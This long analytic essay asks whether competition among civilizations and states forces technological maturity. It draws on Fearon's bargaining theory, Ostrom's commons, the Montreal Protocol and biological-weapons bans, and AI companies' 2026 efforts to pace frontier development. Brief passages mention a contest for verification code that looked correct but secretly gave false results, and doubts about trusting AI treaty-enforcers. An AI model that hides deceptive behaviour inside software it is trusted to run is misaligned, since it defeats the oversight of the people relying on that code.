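Carl Sagan and William Newman gave the best-known argument that aggressive civilizations would not take over the Galaxy. They made it in 1983 in reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought that self-replicating probes could fill the Galaxy fairly quickly and that their absence meant we were alone. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Sagan and Newman said that civilizations devoted to territory and violence do not survive long after they develop apocalyptic weapons. The survivors have learned to live with others in mutual respect. Sagan and Newman held that this must be true of every state and almost every individual, presumably because a single exception could use the weapons. The societies that last long enough to settle much of the Galaxy are therefore "precisely those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism."

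This argument also relies on selection, but the selection is against competitors. Hanson quotes a similar argument from the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who thought limits to growth would leave the Galaxy to stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations.

Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, had already given a different reason to expect slow expansion. A population growing by 2% a year would make every habitable planet within about 160 light-years as crowded as Earth within 500 years, even if its colonists travelled at the speed of light. Growth would then have to slow, whatever anyone wanted. They concluded that long-lived civilizations must strictly control their populations and would send out few colonists. In their model, a civilization with slow population growth would take about 30 million years to reach us from roughly 200 light-years away, and one with no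 growth would take about 13 billion years.

Critics have disputed that crowding drives settlement. As *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) notes in its account of the debate, sending people to the stars would hardly relieve overcrowding, and crowding probably did not cause most human migrations. People might leave for other reasons while their population stayed constant. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, recalculated the longest time a spacefaring species should need to settle its galaxy and got less than a billion years.

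Wright and colleagues also say that many such arguments involve a "monocultural fallacy", meaning that they explain why we haven't detected other civilizations with something that would have to be true of every one of them. Suppose 99% of civilizations destroy themselves before they expand. The chance that all of them did so is about 90% if the Galaxy has had only ten civilizations, but about 0.004% if it has had a thousand.

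This is a strong objection to using self-destruction to explain why we see no aliens. It is much weaker against the claim that competition usually ends in disaster. If 990 out of 1,000 civilizations destroy themselves, the other ten may fill the Galaxy, but competition would still not have brought the typical civilization to maturity.

Hanson's alternative doesn't require violent societies to survive their own weapons, because his model begins with colonization well under way. Sagan and Newman could therefore be right about which civilizations leave home even if Hanson is right about what happens to their descendants. Sagan and Newman also treat aggression and expansion as nearly the same trait, but a society can settle an empty star system without attacking anyone. A peaceful society might expand quickly, and selection for speed could then begin among its colonies.

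*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes another suggestion by Sagan and Newman, that some civilizations might build machines to hunt self-replicating probes. These machines could slow expansion, but they would also start a new arms race with the probes.

For the completion conjecture, the most dangerous period probably comes after a civilization invents weapons that can destroy it and before it has spread too far for one war to do so. Competition may shorten this period but make each century of it more dangerous. Suppose a cooperative world would need 2,000 years to get through, with a 2% chance of destruction per century. Its chance of surviving would be about 67%. Competition that halved the time would improve these odds only if the risk stayed below about 4% per century. At 5%, the chance of surviving would fall to 60%.

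Nobody knows the real figures. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without destroying civilization, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the risk had been 1% a year, or about 63% a century, civilization would have had a 44% chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026. Survival is also the only outcome we could have observed, because nobody would be making this calculation if civilization had been destroyed.

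A race could also end badly without a war. In *The 'Sustainability Solution' to the Fermi Paradox*, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggest that civilizations that grow too fast may exhaust their resources and collapse, leaving only slower ones. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) replies that fast-growing societies won on Earth, at the expense of peoples such as the !Kung San of southern Africa, and that the world's population now seems likely to level off without a collapse. These points are reasonable, but we can't judge how often such races end in collapse from one planet whose future is still unknown. The survivors of a collapse might also rebuild and start competing again. Recurrent collapse is one of the four kinds of future that Bostrom considers for humanity.

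The race could also end because one civilization wins it. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) proposes that the first civilization to travel between the stars wipes out all its potential competitors, probably without noticing, the way a construction crew destroys an anthill. The winner might have advanced technology by then, but it would have no rival to push it to develop more.

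### What would take an arms race to maturity?

An arms race could end in technological maturity if its discoveries spread to nearly every other field, the competitors survived, and somebody still had a reason to look for the last improvements.

These conditions are hard to satisfy all at once. Frightened rivals spend more on research, but they also keep more secrets and take more risks. Rivals who are secure share more and are less likely to destroy each other, but they can decide that they have enough. The most favourable case would probably be a long contest between well-matched societies that were safe from sudden defeat and still traded and published. It would also help if the outcome depended on whole economies, not just on the weapons available when a war began. Long contests give rulers a reason to care about harvests, medicine, schools and basic science, so a much wider range of technology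 would help them win. Even then, they would have no competitive reason to pursue discoveries that didn't affect the result.

Curiosity might be enough to produce the discoveries that competition neglects, because they should become easier to make as general knowledge and wealth increase. Wright and colleagues give the output of a Sun-like star as about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A civilization that captured all of it and left one trillionth to hobbyists would give them more than ten times as much power as humanity generates today. If Shulman is right that a handicap of a trillionth hardly matters in a race between galaxies, even fierce competition might take a very long time to eliminate the hobbyists.

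Competition would explain how such a civilization became so powerful, but not why it went on to learn things that didn't help it win. Somebody would have to want to know them. The claim that technology reaches its maximum even if nobody wants it would then be true only of capabilities that help competitors win, and perhaps of others that follow from them by accident.

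## Can competitors stop?

Rivals who are tired of a race can leave it only if leaving is safe or if the others leave too. Assadi describes three conditions that would make this possible. A world government could forbid things that bring an advantage but almost nobody wants. Independent states or firms could agree to give those things up and enforce the agreement themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its neighbours. Any of these would remove the pressure to develop technology, but people may still choose to keep developing it.

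### A government for the whole world

Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force in its territory. A government that held this monopoly everywhere could ban a weapon without worrying that a foreign rival would build it. Its power would have to extend to settlements in space. Bostrom likewise says that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies or aliens were within reach.

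*The Future of Human Evolution* proposes that such a government could keep competition but change what it rewards. For example, if two societies of equal size were growing by 2% and 1% a year, the government could tax the first and subsidize the second until both grew by 1.5% and neither displaced the other.

Bostrom's main reason for expecting a singleton is that people have organized themselves in larger and larger units, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions. Assadi sees a similar trend in the history of life, from single cells to bodies to ant colonies. But he also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

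States might voluntarily give up power to international bodies, but so far they have given up very little. The International Atomic Energy Agency can help a country with civilian nuclear power and withhold that help if the country seems to want a bomb, but it can't use force. A disaster or a new ideology might change governments' minds. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Assadi remarks that someone in 600 AD who wondered which power would unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium, not Islam, which did not yet exist.

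The alternative is conquest. Industrialization took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That seems a little high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Assadi acknowledges that even 95% might not be enough if the remaining 5% had nuclear weapons. Conquest would be easier if only one country learned to block nuclear missiles.

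New technology could make a singleton more or less likely. Bostrom expects better surveillance and lie detection to help bring one about, and widespread encryption to hinder any singleton that depends on central control.

### Why rivals fail to make a deal

Without a government above them, rivals have to bargain. An arms race or a war wastes resources, so there should be some deal that leaves every side better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states don't always find it. Suppose two states are dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability *p*, and the costs of war to the two sides are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>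 as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both states are certain they would win, each demands at least $80 and no split can satisfy them. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, or to hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance, provided it attacked immediately. Japan had offered compromises, and Russia might have accepted one if it had known how good the Japanese army was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could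 not explain its plan of attack without ruining it.

The other reason is that a state may be unable to bind itself to keep a promise. This matters especially for technology, because a new invention can change who is stronger. Suppose states A and B have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, and a war would cost each of them $20. If they fight now, A has an 80% chance of winning all $200, so war is worth $140 to A. But B is about to perfect a new weapon, which will cut A's chances to 10%. Even if B gave A all of this year's $100, that would be $40 too little. B would also promise $50 of next year's money, which would leave both states better off than a war. But by next year B would have the weapon and no reason to pay, since A would lose $10 on average by fighting over the money. A therefore attacks now, although both states would prefer the deal.

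*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's reasons to AI and argues that the second especially creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The same difficulty can prevent an agreement to stop research. A leading state might offer to share the benefits of a discovery if the others stop looking for it, but once it has made the discovery, they may have no way to make it share.

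Fearon is more optimistic about assurance games, in which each side would hold back if it knew the others would. He thinks it far-fetched that two states would stay trapped in one for long, because they could solve the problem by talking. His view may be too optimistic when a mistake would be fatal and either side could be lying, but it suggests that many races continue because of something harder to fix than a misunderstanding.

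Assadi describes several inventions that might help. Cryptographic methods might let a country prove, without revealing where its submarines are, that it could retaliate against an attack. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader was. Countries could also deposit money with a neutral party and forfeit it if they broke an agreement, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for climate treaties. In the example above, a deposit of a little more than $50 would be enough, but only if the rising state could not seize it. Future rivals might build robots together to enforce their treaties.

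They may find it difficult to trust the robots' software. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write code for checking whether an object was a real nuclear warhead. The code had to look correct to expert readers but secretly give false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts it, because systems built like today's may not understand their own workings much better than people understand their brains. Technology could also make people better at deception.

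### Fishermen who manage without a ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many cases of people successfully sharing a limited resource that no government or private owner controlled. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) reports that many communities have looked after shared resources for long periods while others have failed, although the conventional theory predicted that users would always ruin them.

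One of Assadi's examples is the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* reports about 100 registered fishermen with 45 small boats in the late 1970s. The fishermen listed fishing spots that were far enough apart not to interfere with each other, and drew lots for them. Each day every boat moved to the next spot, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishermen enforced the rules themselves. Cheating was hard to hide, because a boat in the wrong place was usually in a spot assigned to someone who wanted to use it.

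*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists features that successful arrangements share: clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, users who can help change the rules, and monitors who check users' behaviour. Competition between states can lack most of these. It is hard to predict who might enter a technological race in twenty years, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than a fishing boat. A state that cheats might also gain a weapon that leaves nobody able to punish it, whereas a fisherman who cheats gains some extra fish and his neighbours can punish him the next day.

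### Three bans

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful agreement to give up a technology. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and useful in refrigerators and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and they later agreed to end it almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries with the costs.

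Keeping CFCs offered no great advantage, because chemical companies could develop substitutes. For some countries, giving them up was worthwhile whatever others did. Estimates based on a 1988 analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the cuts to the United States at about $21 billion, and the benefit at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others soon traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

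The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969. Its officials doubted that germs were reliable weapons, and the country already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

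The Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from the programme. A secret weapon can't deter anyone, and this one did nothing to save the country from collapse. So governments may pursue even a weapon of doubtful value if they can hide it and suspect that others are doing the same. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and might expose commercial secrets and defences against biological attack. This is Fearon's problem of private information again, because a country may be unable to prove its innocence without revealing valuable secrets.

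Human reproductive cloning has faced much looser restrictions. Many countries banned attempts to clone people soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, but there is no binding worldwide treaty. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and many countries voted against it. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned baby, but countries also have little reason to try. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and even with a perfected method, a cloned baby would take some twenty years to grow up and might not share the original's talents.

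Governments may treat cloning similarly because their elites think alike, rather than because they struck a bargain. Robin Hanson thinks the elites of different countries are merging into a single group with shared opinions, which could one day act somewhat like a world government. If he is right, countries can restrain themselves without any agreement as long as the people who run them want that group's approval.

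None of these technologies offered a large and lasting advantage to a country that kept it while others gave it up. Nuclear weapons do offer such an advantage, and restraint has been only partly successful. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But many countries without nuclear weapons have an ally that promises to use its own in their defence, and the countries that already had large arsenals have kept them.

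### Are some technologies inevitable?

In 2025 Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, published an essay called *The future of AI is already written*. The essay compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, not a ship whose captain can choose a course. Like Heilbroner, Mechanize cites simultaneous discoveries as evidence, and it adds that the civilizations of the Americas developed cities, roads and markets without contact with Eurasia. It goes further than he did, concluding that people can't keep refusing a technology that offers a great advantage. It therefore expects AI to take over nearly all human work.

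Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. It is weaker evidence that deliberate restraint would fail, because nobody was trying to prevent most of those discoveries. Mechanize, whose business is automation, also has a commercial interest in concluding that automation is inevitable, though that doesn't make the conclusion false.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace lists examples of restraint, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She also mentions vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Grace finds human genetic engineering especially striking because it could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even without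 a treaty. China imprisoned one of its scientists, He Jiankui, after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies.

These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever would be useful. They are less of a problem for Bostrom's completion conjecture, which allows for long delays. The ban on strep A trials lasted nearly thirty years and then ended. Genetic engineering might bring a country large benefits, but only after a generation, and few leaders stay in office that long. If a neighbour raised a generation of much more capable people, the countries that had held back might soon adopt the technology too.

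The legal scholar Matthijs Maas warns in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people easily overlook technological restraint, because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. It can also be hard to tell whether people abandoned a project out of restraint or because it would not have worked. The United States, for instance, spent years trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber and gave up in 1961. The aircraft was dangerous, but long-range missiles had also made it unnecessary.

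Both sides can explain away counterexamples. A believer in inevitability can say that an abandoned technology offered too little, or that somebody will build it later. A sceptic can say that people never seriously tried to prevent a technology that did spread. A fair test would have to identify in advance a technology that offers a large advantage, that people could build, and that many of them want to delay.

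### AI companies in 2026

The most advanced AI comes close to this description. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. It said that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

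Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the leaders of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably.

In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than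 a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Using its model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues.

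Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that continuing this practice while AI takes over AI research would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate 37 days for a similar milestone. They say the delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates are fairly close, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent.

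These measures show that a company can hold back a little while its rivals continue, but not that it could bear the consequences of stopping. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. Anthropic's strategy also requires it to stay near the front, since he thinks a leading company can do more to make others copy its safety practices. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this encourages the others to race as well.

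Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. According to Amodei, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for similar steps across the industry. Evaluators could help with Fearon's first problem if they let companies know what their rivals were doing. They wouldn't solve the second, because a company can still withdraw from a voluntary agreement when it sees a chance to get ahead.

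An American agreement would not bind China either. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international deal. His group recommends pausing research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resuming it only if negotiations fail. This could work if the two countries are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would use the pause to catch up.

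Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He also doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is ahead. His argument is convincing within one country, because a law that slowed every American company equally would remove much of the pressure they put on each other, as a world government would for states.

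### Ignoring the neighbours

A society that nobody can conquer does not need a treaty. Assadi's example is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. For thousands of years, the islanders did not have to be strong or even know they had rivals, because no farming society could send enough people across the sea to displace them easily.

Their safety lasted only until someone else built better ships. Tokugawa Japan lost its protection in much the same way. A society that relies on strong defences therefore has to keep improving them, unless its advantage comes from something nobody can change. Assadi mentions one possibility, the expansion of the universe, which over tens of billions of years will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. The groups could then no longer compete with each other, though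 competition could continue within each one.

Strong defences protect what a society already has, but they don't give it a share of anything unclaimed. Hanson's colonists can drop out of the race and keep their own star, yet those who continue may still get the rest of the universe. Easy defence may be enough if "choosing the future" means choosing what happens at home, but if it means choosing what happens to most of the universe, easy defence helps only those who have already claimed their territory. As Assadi notes, people would first have to compete hard and put off what they really wanted, and not everyone would be so patient.

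Defence also affects the other two ways of stopping. Fearon shows that bargains are harder to keep when whoever strikes first has an advantage. In the earlier example, two states divide $100, and war costs each of them $20. If the state that attacks first wins 60% of the time, neither has a reason to attack as long as each gets at least $40. If the attacker wins 75% of the time, each needs at least $55, and the $100 can't cover both. But if the attacker wins only 40% of the time, any split that gives each state at least $20 is stable. Agreements are therefore easier when defence is easier than attack, but creating a world government by conquest is harder.

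### How likely is it that nothing stops the race?

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, the kind that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

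He doesn't put numbers in it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that strong coordination also fails if none does, and a 50% chance that defence has no strong advantage if both fail. The bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%. These probabilities assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, the bound falls to about 19%.

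The second and third probabilities have to take account of the earlier failures. The distrust that prevents a world government might also prevent treaties, so estimating each probability separately could make the bound too low. If defence takes few resources, separate estimates could instead make the bound too high, since that might be why nobody united the world.

The product is a lower bound only if an unchosen future is certain when all three conditions are absent. Assadi states that the argument depends on this. But the pressure might be too weak to matter, or rivals might happen to want similar things or keep their values throughout the race, as Carl Shulman expects his happy colonists to do. If the chance of an unchosen future without any of the three conditions is 80% instead of 100%, that path contributes only about 17%, and 21% is no longer a lower bound. An unchosen future could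 also occur when one of the conditions is present, for example if a world government forms too late, falls apart or never uses its powers. These possibilities would have to be added to the total.

Assadi concludes that dismissing the danger requires high confidence that at least one of the conditions will hold. It doesn't require high confidence in any particular one. If each had a 78% chance of holding after the earlier ones had failed, the chance of all of them failing would be about 1%.

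The calculation is also about whether people choose their future, not how much technology they develop. A world government might want every technology it could get, and a future that people did not choose might stagnate. So even a firm estimate of 21% would not be the probability that competition drives civilization to technological maturity.

### What stopping could cost

Restraint can lead to deaths even when it works, as with the strep A vaccines. If only some rivals hold back, it can also leave a dangerous technology in the hands of the least careful. After 1972, for example, the Soviet Union had an enormous offensive biological weapons programme while the United States had none.

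A world government carries a much larger risk. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears a global totalitarian state that might never fall. Its subjects would have nowhere to flee and no freer country to compare with their own. The state could also let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks its rulers might prefer stagnation, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threaten them. Hanson adds that large organizations tend to decay as they age, and that a world government would have no competitors to replace it.

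Bostrom, who thinks a good singleton could prevent terrible outcomes, takes this problem seriously. When there are many states, a badly run one may lose people to its neighbours, copy their reforms or be invaded. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming permanently tyrannical. With a single government, everyone has a 10% chance of living under tyranny together. With ten independent and equally populous ones, the average share of people under tyranny is still 10%, but the chance that all ten become tyrannical is one in ten billion. The free states could take in refugees, though they could also be conquered, as in Schmookler's parable.

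Bostrom imagines a singleton that enforces only a few basic rules, such as a ban on war, and leaves people to live in many different kinds of society. This would preserve some of the benefits of competition. But to prevent a dangerous invention, the singleton would have to know what was going on in every laboratory, and with that knowledge it could easily do more than enforce a few rules.

Even well-meaning rulers could make a permanent mistake. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers the hope that people with enough time and very intelligent AI advisers would eventually agree about what is good. If so, even a dictator might eventually create an excellent world. Forethought is sceptical. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose, and they may disagree much more once they have plenty of both. The essay compares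 moral reflection to walking. People who set off from the same place in any direction are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

Forethought also points out that many past reforms happened because mistreated people protested or went on strike. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital workers designed never to complain. A world government might therefore mistreat them indefinitely without noticing any problem. Competition doesn't reliably correct this kind of mistake either, because treating chickens better usually makes a country's eggs more expensive.

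## Does this undermine technological maturity as a measure of humanity's potential?

Whether people should want to stop the race depends partly on what they would lose by stopping. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He then used technological maturity to sort the possible disasters into four classes:

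- *Extinction.* Humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation.* Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, keeps collapsing or levels off.
- *Flawed realization.* Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is bad and beyond repair.
- *Subsequent ruination.* Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

In this scheme, maturity is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it. A civilization that permanently levels off before reaching maturity has suffered an existential catastrophe, even if everyone in it is happy.

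### The techno-utopian approach

In *Democratising Risk* (2024, revised from a paper circulated in 2021), Cremer and Kemp object to building a goal like this into the definition of risk. They think a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field and rests on three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that ways of living beyond the present human one are worth exploring. Total utilitarianism is the belief that people should maximize total well-being, including by creating more happy people. Strong longtermism is the belief that, in some situations at least, the best choice is the one with the best expected effect on the far future. Cremer and Kemp call this approach an ideal type, so a particular author may not hold all three.

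One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is a society that lives sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme puts it in the same general category as a nuclear war that soon kills everyone. Bostrom needn't think the two are equally bad, but Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find even the comparison strange.

Total utilitarianism can lead someone to measure humanity's potential by technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp cite one estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth, and another of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives if it spreads through space. If only the number of happy lives matters, staying on Earth achieves just one part in 10⁴² of what is possible. Someone who cares more about justice, or about people who already exist, has no reason to accept this calculation. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a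 quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they argue that researchers who advise governments should not rely on a single unusual set of values. They would study what could kill people separately from the ethical question of which future is best.

They also argue that the pursuit of maturity creates most of the danger. They cite a best guess that natural hazards carry a risk of extinction between zero and 0.05% per century, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of any existential catastrophe in the next century. If those risks stayed constant, a society that faced only natural hazards, at the top of that range, would have an even chance of lasting about 138,000 years, compared with about 380 years for one that faced Ord's risk. This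 is a strong point against hurrying, although Ord hopes humanity can reduce the risk.

But at the same risk of 0.05% per century, the billion-year society would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even a million years without better protection. In about a billion years, the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable anyway. Bostrom has a good case that long survival requires advanced technology, but it doesn't follow that it requires nearly the maximum, since people could deflect asteroids with much less.

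### If competition is the cause

Cremer and Kemp suspect that the approach also depends on technological determinism. They consider Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition more sophisticated than Bostrom's completion conjecture, but complain that both cause scholars to dismiss the option of stopping. As a counterexample, they mention the American military's attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of such methods and seems to have curtailed research. The example is not very strong, because nobody had shown that changing the weather was a reliable way to win wars.

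They can't tell whether this determinism is a prediction or a recommendation. The argument from competition helps separate the two, because it gives a reason to expect technological maturity that doesn't depend on anyone thinking maturity is good.

Competitive pressure therefore weakens a common argument for technology, that so many societies would hardly have adopted it unless it was valuable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that technology mostly benefits people, and a 95% chance that societies would converge on it if so. If there were only a 20% chance that they would converge otherwise, seeing them converge should raise that person's confidence that technology is mostly beneficial from 50% to 83%. But if competition raised that 20% chance to 90%, their confidence should rise only to 51%. The adoption of technologies that people want even when they have no rivals, such as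 anaesthetics, is much better evidence of value.

Cremer and Kemp add that a technology may spread because it suits the powerful. They say that water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines early in the industrial revolution, but factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many desperate people needed work. This is a good reason to doubt that the best machine always wins, but not to doubt selection, because an owner with cheaper workers could undersell the others.

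Nor should people welcome maturity just because they can't avoid it, any more than they should welcome death for that reason. If maturity were inevitable for any civilization that survived, it would also be a poor measure of success. Suppose that 98 of 100 surviving civilizations reach maturity, and that only 20 turn out well, all of them mature. Learning that a civilization had reached maturity would raise the estimated chance that it had turned out well from 20% to 20.4%. Cremer and Kemp point out the irony that many of the writers they criticize dread humanity being locked into a single path, when humanity is already locked in if nobody can refuse dangerous technologies.

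Technological maturity would not be worthless just because competition produced it. The malaria drug artemisinin came from a military project, and it works just as well for civilians. Eyes evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but people also enjoy what they see.

How a civilization gained a capability can still be evidence about how it will use it. Suppose a modest civilization can do 10 units of good or 10 of harm, while a mature one can do 1,000 of either. If each has a 60% chance of using its power well, the modest civilization is worth 2 on average and the mature one 200. If a long competition has cut that chance to 40%, they are worth −2 and −200. Maturity increases the size of the average value, but doesn't determine whether it is positive or negative. If misused power did no harm, the mature civilization would be worth more in both cases.

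### What could a mature civilization still choose?

Bostrom can accept nearly all of this, since he already distinguishes technological development from progress. His 2013 scheme has two classes for technologically mature civilizations that fail, and one of them includes an advanced society with no conscious beings to benefit from it. He also counted competition among the ways to fail, describing a civilization that reaches maturity in good condition but splits into competing factions, after which war or unwelcome evolution ruins it.

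He also has a reason to value maturity that doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. People are deeply uncertain about what is ultimately good, so he thinks they should preserve and improve their ability to recognize it and act on it. A civilization with great powers and the wisdom to use them could create whatever it decided was best. It could still choose to live simply, while a society that had never developed the technology could not choose a way of life that required it.

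The argument from competition is strongest as an objection to measuring humanity's potential by technological maturity. A mature civilization with dangerous neighbours might be unable to choose a simple life, even if everyone on all sides preferred one. It would be physically able to live in almost any way, but would have very little choice. A better measure of potential would therefore include whether people can act together on their decisions, as well as what their technology can do. This supports Bostrom's interest in a singleton more than it supports maturity as a goal in itself.

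Ord tries to avoid choosing an ideal in advance. He treats humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it, and proposes that people first make themselves safe and then spend a long time reflecting on what they want. Cremer and Kemp reply that people need some idea of what is worth protecting before they can say what threatens it. Making the world safe would also favor some values over others. Some people see slowing technology down as a safety measure, for instance, while others see it as the loss of a valuable future.

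They propose letting a much wider public judge such risks. That would help show what people want, but a vote in one country doesn't bind rival countries. If competition is as strong as its theorists believe, citizens who chose a slower path would still need one of the three escapes Assadi describes.

### Value erosion

In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe called the gradual loss of what people care about through competition "value erosion". Companies that race to build AI may sacrifice safety for speed, and he thinks the same can happen to anything that gets in the way of winning. He suggests privacy, relative equality and markets that no single firm controls as possible present-day examples. In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) mentions Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress. If anyone suggested breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer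 that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

No single step has to look like a disaster. If two rivals each gave up 2% of something they valued every decade to keep up with the other, they would have 82% of it left after a century and 13% after a thousand years, and neither would be ahead. Dafoe thinks this slowness could make erosion easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe, but could also mean nobody treats it as urgent.

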